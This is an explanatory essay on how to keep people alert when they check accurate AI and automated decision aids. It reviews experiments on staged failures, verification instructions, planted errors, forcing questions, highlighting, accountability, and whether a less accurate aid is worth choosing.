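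People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Using the person's answer on those questions and the AI's on the rest would have raised accuracy 8.9 points above the AI's alone, but the arrangement the researchers tested raised it by 0.4 points. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person.

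Xu and colleagues then focused on questions where the AI was least confident, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The help made people better at adopting the AI's right answers, but it is uncertain whether it also made them better at catching its mistakes.

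In the main comparison, people answered the questions without seeing the AI's answers, so complacency cannot explain why they did not do better. The AI was wrong on 31.1% of the questions, and people answered about 29% of those correctly (8.9% of all questions). A reviewer might catch more than 29% of the errors, because people may spot a mistake that they could not have avoided themselves, especially if they can look things up. But people would have to catch more than 60% of a 75% accurate aid's errors, over twice the 29% found here, to leave fewer errors than a 90% accurate aid that nobody checks.

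## Keeping people alert without making the aid worse

A less accurate aid gives people more reason to check its output and more practice in recognising mistakes, but it also makes more errors. Employers and researchers have tried to keep people equally alert when the aid is accurate by letting them see it fail during training, making checks easier or compulsory, planting known errors, or holding people responsible for what they miss.

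### Seeing the aid fail

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether one early failure by an aid makes people supervise it better. They had 88 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Whenever something broke, an aid named the fault and, if the student agreed, managed the repair. Students could verify the diagnosis first by clicking on gauges, tank levels and graphs, which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers had told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before accepting it.

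For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault, then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before making a final error. The other half saw the same sequence without the initial error. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
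| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The early failure made students much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, but this result is based on 11 mistakes, and most of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one student. An exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives p = 0.049 for the totals, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

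The evidence on checking is somewhat firmer. In the long sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, against 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and slowly recovered, but they kept checking as much as before, so a trust survey late in the session would have wrongly suggested that the lesson was wearing off. The long sessions lasted only about two hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through months of correct diagnoses.

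A lack of feedback may explain why the three early errors in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had no such effect. Their participants apparently never learned which suggestions were wrong. In the space capsule experiment, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students found out that the aid had misled them. Training that includes failures should therefore show people afterwards any failures they missed.

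Such training probably helps most with very accurate aids. Someone who uses a 90% accurate aid and finds out the right answers will on average see an error within the first ten outputs, even without training. With an aid that fails once in 1,000 outputs, a new user could work for weeks before seeing an error.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to check it, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Manzey and colleagues had seen signs of this in an earlier experiment, in which 18 of 42 students with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, 11 of them after opening all the necessary readings. The students who caught that error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it did not slow down. An employer could not detect this difference by counting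 how many records a reviewer opens.

### Explaining the errors, or demanding a check

Telling people to check an aid is easier than staging failures. Skitka compared several ways of telling them in the second study of her NASA report. Working alone or in pairs, 144 students flew the same kind of simulated flights as in her first study, with an aid that gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six other events.

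| What the students heard in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify them | 3.31 |
| They must verify them, with an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a significant difference, which fits Vicente and Matute's finding that warning people about AI errors helps them reject wrong advice. The students who heard the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

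Showing half of the students the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid had no measurable effect. The word appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it gave no hint about which ones to check. Adding a second crew member did not help either, but the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so they were not free to watch the screen.

None of these measures reduced omission errors. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. People told to verify the aid's announcements are cued to check only when it makes one, so they have to remember on their own to look for events it misses.

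### Planted errors

Airport security makes rare targets less rare through threat image projection, which shows screeners fictitious guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of bags at times they cannot predict. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of working screeners in which 4% of the images contained a projected threat. If one bag in 10,000 held a real weapon, projection at that rate would make screeners see an apparent weapon about 400 times as often as they would without it.

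Projected threats probably help, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. But 4% is still low compared with the 50% that experimenters often use for high prevalence, and Donnelly and colleagues say only that projected threats may aid detection. They report no comparison of how many real weapons screeners find with and without projection. That comparison is hard to make, because real weapons are so rare and nobody can count the ones that got through. Testers would have to carry dummy weapons through checkpoints with and without projection.

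An employer could do something similar with AI output. Suppose Ben's employer wants him to see errors as often as Ana does. His program makes 100 errors in 1,000 labels, so the employer would have to add 200 labels that it knows are wrong. Ben would then review 1,200 labels, of which 25% are wrong.

The benefit of planting errors depends on how Ben responds. In the signal detection example, if he only lowered his threshold to Ana's, he would catch 27 more of the program's own errors but make 50 more false corrections, leaving 111 wrong invoices instead of 88. Planting errors would then be worthwhile only where a missed error does nearly twice as much harm as a false correction. That condition is easily met when screening baggage for weapons, but not for many invoices. The result would be better if the planted errors also made Ben read each invoice more carefully.

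Planted errors may give Ben little reason to check more. He loses nothing by missing one, because his employer already knows the right answer. Only 100 of his 1,200 labels now contain a mistake that matters, so in the earlier example an average check saves 0.67 minutes instead of 0.8, still less than the 1.2 minutes it takes. Knowing about the scheme gives Ben a reason to check more only if missing a planted error has a consequence for him, such as a mark on his record.

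Planting errors also requires software that tracks every planted error and removes the ones the reviewer misses, because one that reaches a client can do the same harm as any other error. Removal is easy with invoice labels but can be harder with contracts. A lawyer might rewrite two other clauses to agree with a planted mistake, and restoring the original sentence would then leave the contract inconsistent.

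The planted errors should also resemble those the aid makes. The reviewers in Beck and colleagues' study caught far more of the mistyped figures than of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. An employer who planted only typing mistakes would train people to look for typing mistakes and would overestimate how well they review. For realistic examples, the employer could insert the aid's past errors into new work.

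Planted errors let an employer measure the detection rate, even if they do nothing for alertness. An employer normally learns only of the errors that somebody caught, so it cannot tell what share of all errors they represent. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends detection tests partly for this reason. It argues that the tests can also show whether people defer too much to an automated checker and whether the checker has silently stopped working.

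### Questions people must answer first

Another approach is to require people to give the aid's output some thought. A cognitive forcing function is a step in a task that people cannot complete without thinking about what they are doing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried two such steps with 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI. The AI wrote a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to answer questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Others had to work out how the result would change if a key step in the plan were different. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither. Everyone then judged whether the AI's work was ready to use.

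The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the what-if questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Yet participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that relied on its staff's opinion to choose between the two exercises would probably have picked the less effective one. Looking for assumptions may work better because it directs people to possible flaws in the AI's plan, while a what-if question makes them think about a plan the AI did not propose.

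Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people disliked the forcing functions that worked best. In work that lasts longer than an experiment, staff who find a question tiresome will learn the quickest acceptable answer, and the question could then become as easy to ignore as Skitka's "Verify". Reducing overreliance also doesn't guarantee a better result, since people who have just spent several minutes looking for weaknesses may reject good drafts too.

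### Highlighting what may be wrong

People might check more if they knew where to look. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports an experiment in which MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this idea on Accenture's business researchers. Chakraborty (2024), an Accenture executive, gives the number of participants as 140 in a commentary titled *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*.

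Each researcher had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, using as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. One group saw plain drafts. A second group saw orange highlighting on statements that might be untrue and, below the draft, a blue list of material ChatGPT had left out. A third group also saw purple highlighting on text that matched reliable sources.

| | Plain draft | Errors and omissions marked | Likely correct text marked too |
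|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | | Not significant | 61% |

People with plain drafts also missed more of the false statements than people with highlighting, by 31% in the first summary and 10% in the second. Marking only the likely problems gave about the same benefit as marking everything and took less time. This fits the checking rule, because highlighting makes errors easier to find and lets people skip the checks least likely to find one. Showing an aid's reasoning can serve the same purpose, although in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment it did not keep people from missing more of the better aid's errors.

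People detected more omissions with the tool, but they still missed about half of the omitted material, even though the tool printed it directly below the draft. They had plenty of time, so they may have skimmed the list or decided that the points did not matter. Their finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to the ChatGPT draft, which suggests that many of them lightly edited the draft instead of writing their own.

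Highlighting is also a second automated aid, with its own accuracy. People helped prepare the highlights in this experiment, so the highlights may have been better than those from a fully automatic tool. If a tool usually marks the errors, people could learn to assume that unmarked text is safe, much as Skitka's participants learned to assume that all was well when their aid was silent. The experimenters left some of the planted errors unhighlighted, which could have shown whether this happened, but their article gives no separate detection rate for those errors.

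All three groups gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for, and their trust in language models did not differ significantly. So the benefit of highlighting probably came from the marks themselves, in which case it would disappear if the marks were removed.

### Accountability

In Skitka's first study, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that people might check more if they knew they would have to answer for the result.

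*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, in which participants flew simulated flights with automated aids. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it and made significantly fewer errors.

Feeling accountable is different from being held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers went back over the data, they found that performance was related instead to how accountable the pilots said they felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case a warning from the airline would change neither. However, Wilkins cites a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick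 in which accountability did improve performance.

An employer also has to decide what to hold people accountable for. If Ben's manager counted only the errors he missed, he could protect himself by changing every label that looked slightly odd, which could spoil some of the 900 correct ones. If she counted only how many invoices he processed, he would stop opening them. Counting the invoices that are still mislabeled at the end avoids both problems, but somebody has to find them, or at least check a random sample of all the invoices.

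### Should anyone choose a less accurate aid?

Some of these methods are weak and others untested, so a less accurate aid is worth considering. Its errors are realistic because they are real. They continue after training ends, and people get used to finding them as part of the job. Nobody has to design a question, maintain a list of planted mistakes or persuade staff to take a warning seriously.

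The best argument for it concerns skill. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff use an automated checker to help find errors, and which decides each period how much practice to pay for. When the checker improves, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In one numerical example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation, but only 21.5% if the checker suddenly becomes unavailable. The organisation with the worst checker detects 86.8% in normal operation and 75.0% without the checker.

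These figures come from assumptions about costs and forgetting, but something similar may happen in medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After several centres introduced an AI to help find them, the detection rate in procedures done without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have lost skill, made less effort or seen different patients.

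The same model also supports choosing the better checker, which gives the organisation a lower total expected cost, even after counting the errors it makes when the checker is down. If the organisation wants staff to keep their skills, it can maintain them directly. In the example, ensuring that staff could find at least half of the errors during any breakdown would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. Regulators already take this approach, without making autopilots or reactor controls less reliable. American airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, and nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter.

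Making an aid less accurate also guarantees more errors, and it helps only if people respond by catching enough of them. Replacing Ben's program with Ana's would add 150 errors per 1,000 invoices from the first day. If Ben catches 40% of his program's errors now, as in the original example, he would have to catch 76% of the new total to miss no more than he does today. He might instead lose patience with the program and stop using it, or start overruling it when it is right. An aid that alternates between good and bad performance, as the computer in the 1993 cockpit experiment did for some participants, has the same drawback whenever it performs badly.

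Anyone who deliberately degrades a good aid still has its original output. If Ben's employer changed some of the program's correct labels to wrong ones before he saw them, then once he had finished, it could change back the ones he missed. He would see just as many errors, and none of the added ones would reach a supplier. This is planting errors, with all the requirements described above, and an employer who can do it has no reason to let the extra errors through.

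Inserting deliberate errors does not work when an output takes effect before anyone can restore the correct one, as when an aid tells a pilot which engine to shut down. Deliberate errors in that kind of aid belong in a simulator. The method also does not apply to a buyer choosing between a cheap product that is 75% accurate and an expensive one that is 90% accurate, because the cheaper product has no better output to restore. It may still be the right choice if the savings pay for enough extra checking, but its errors are a drawback to weigh against its lower price.
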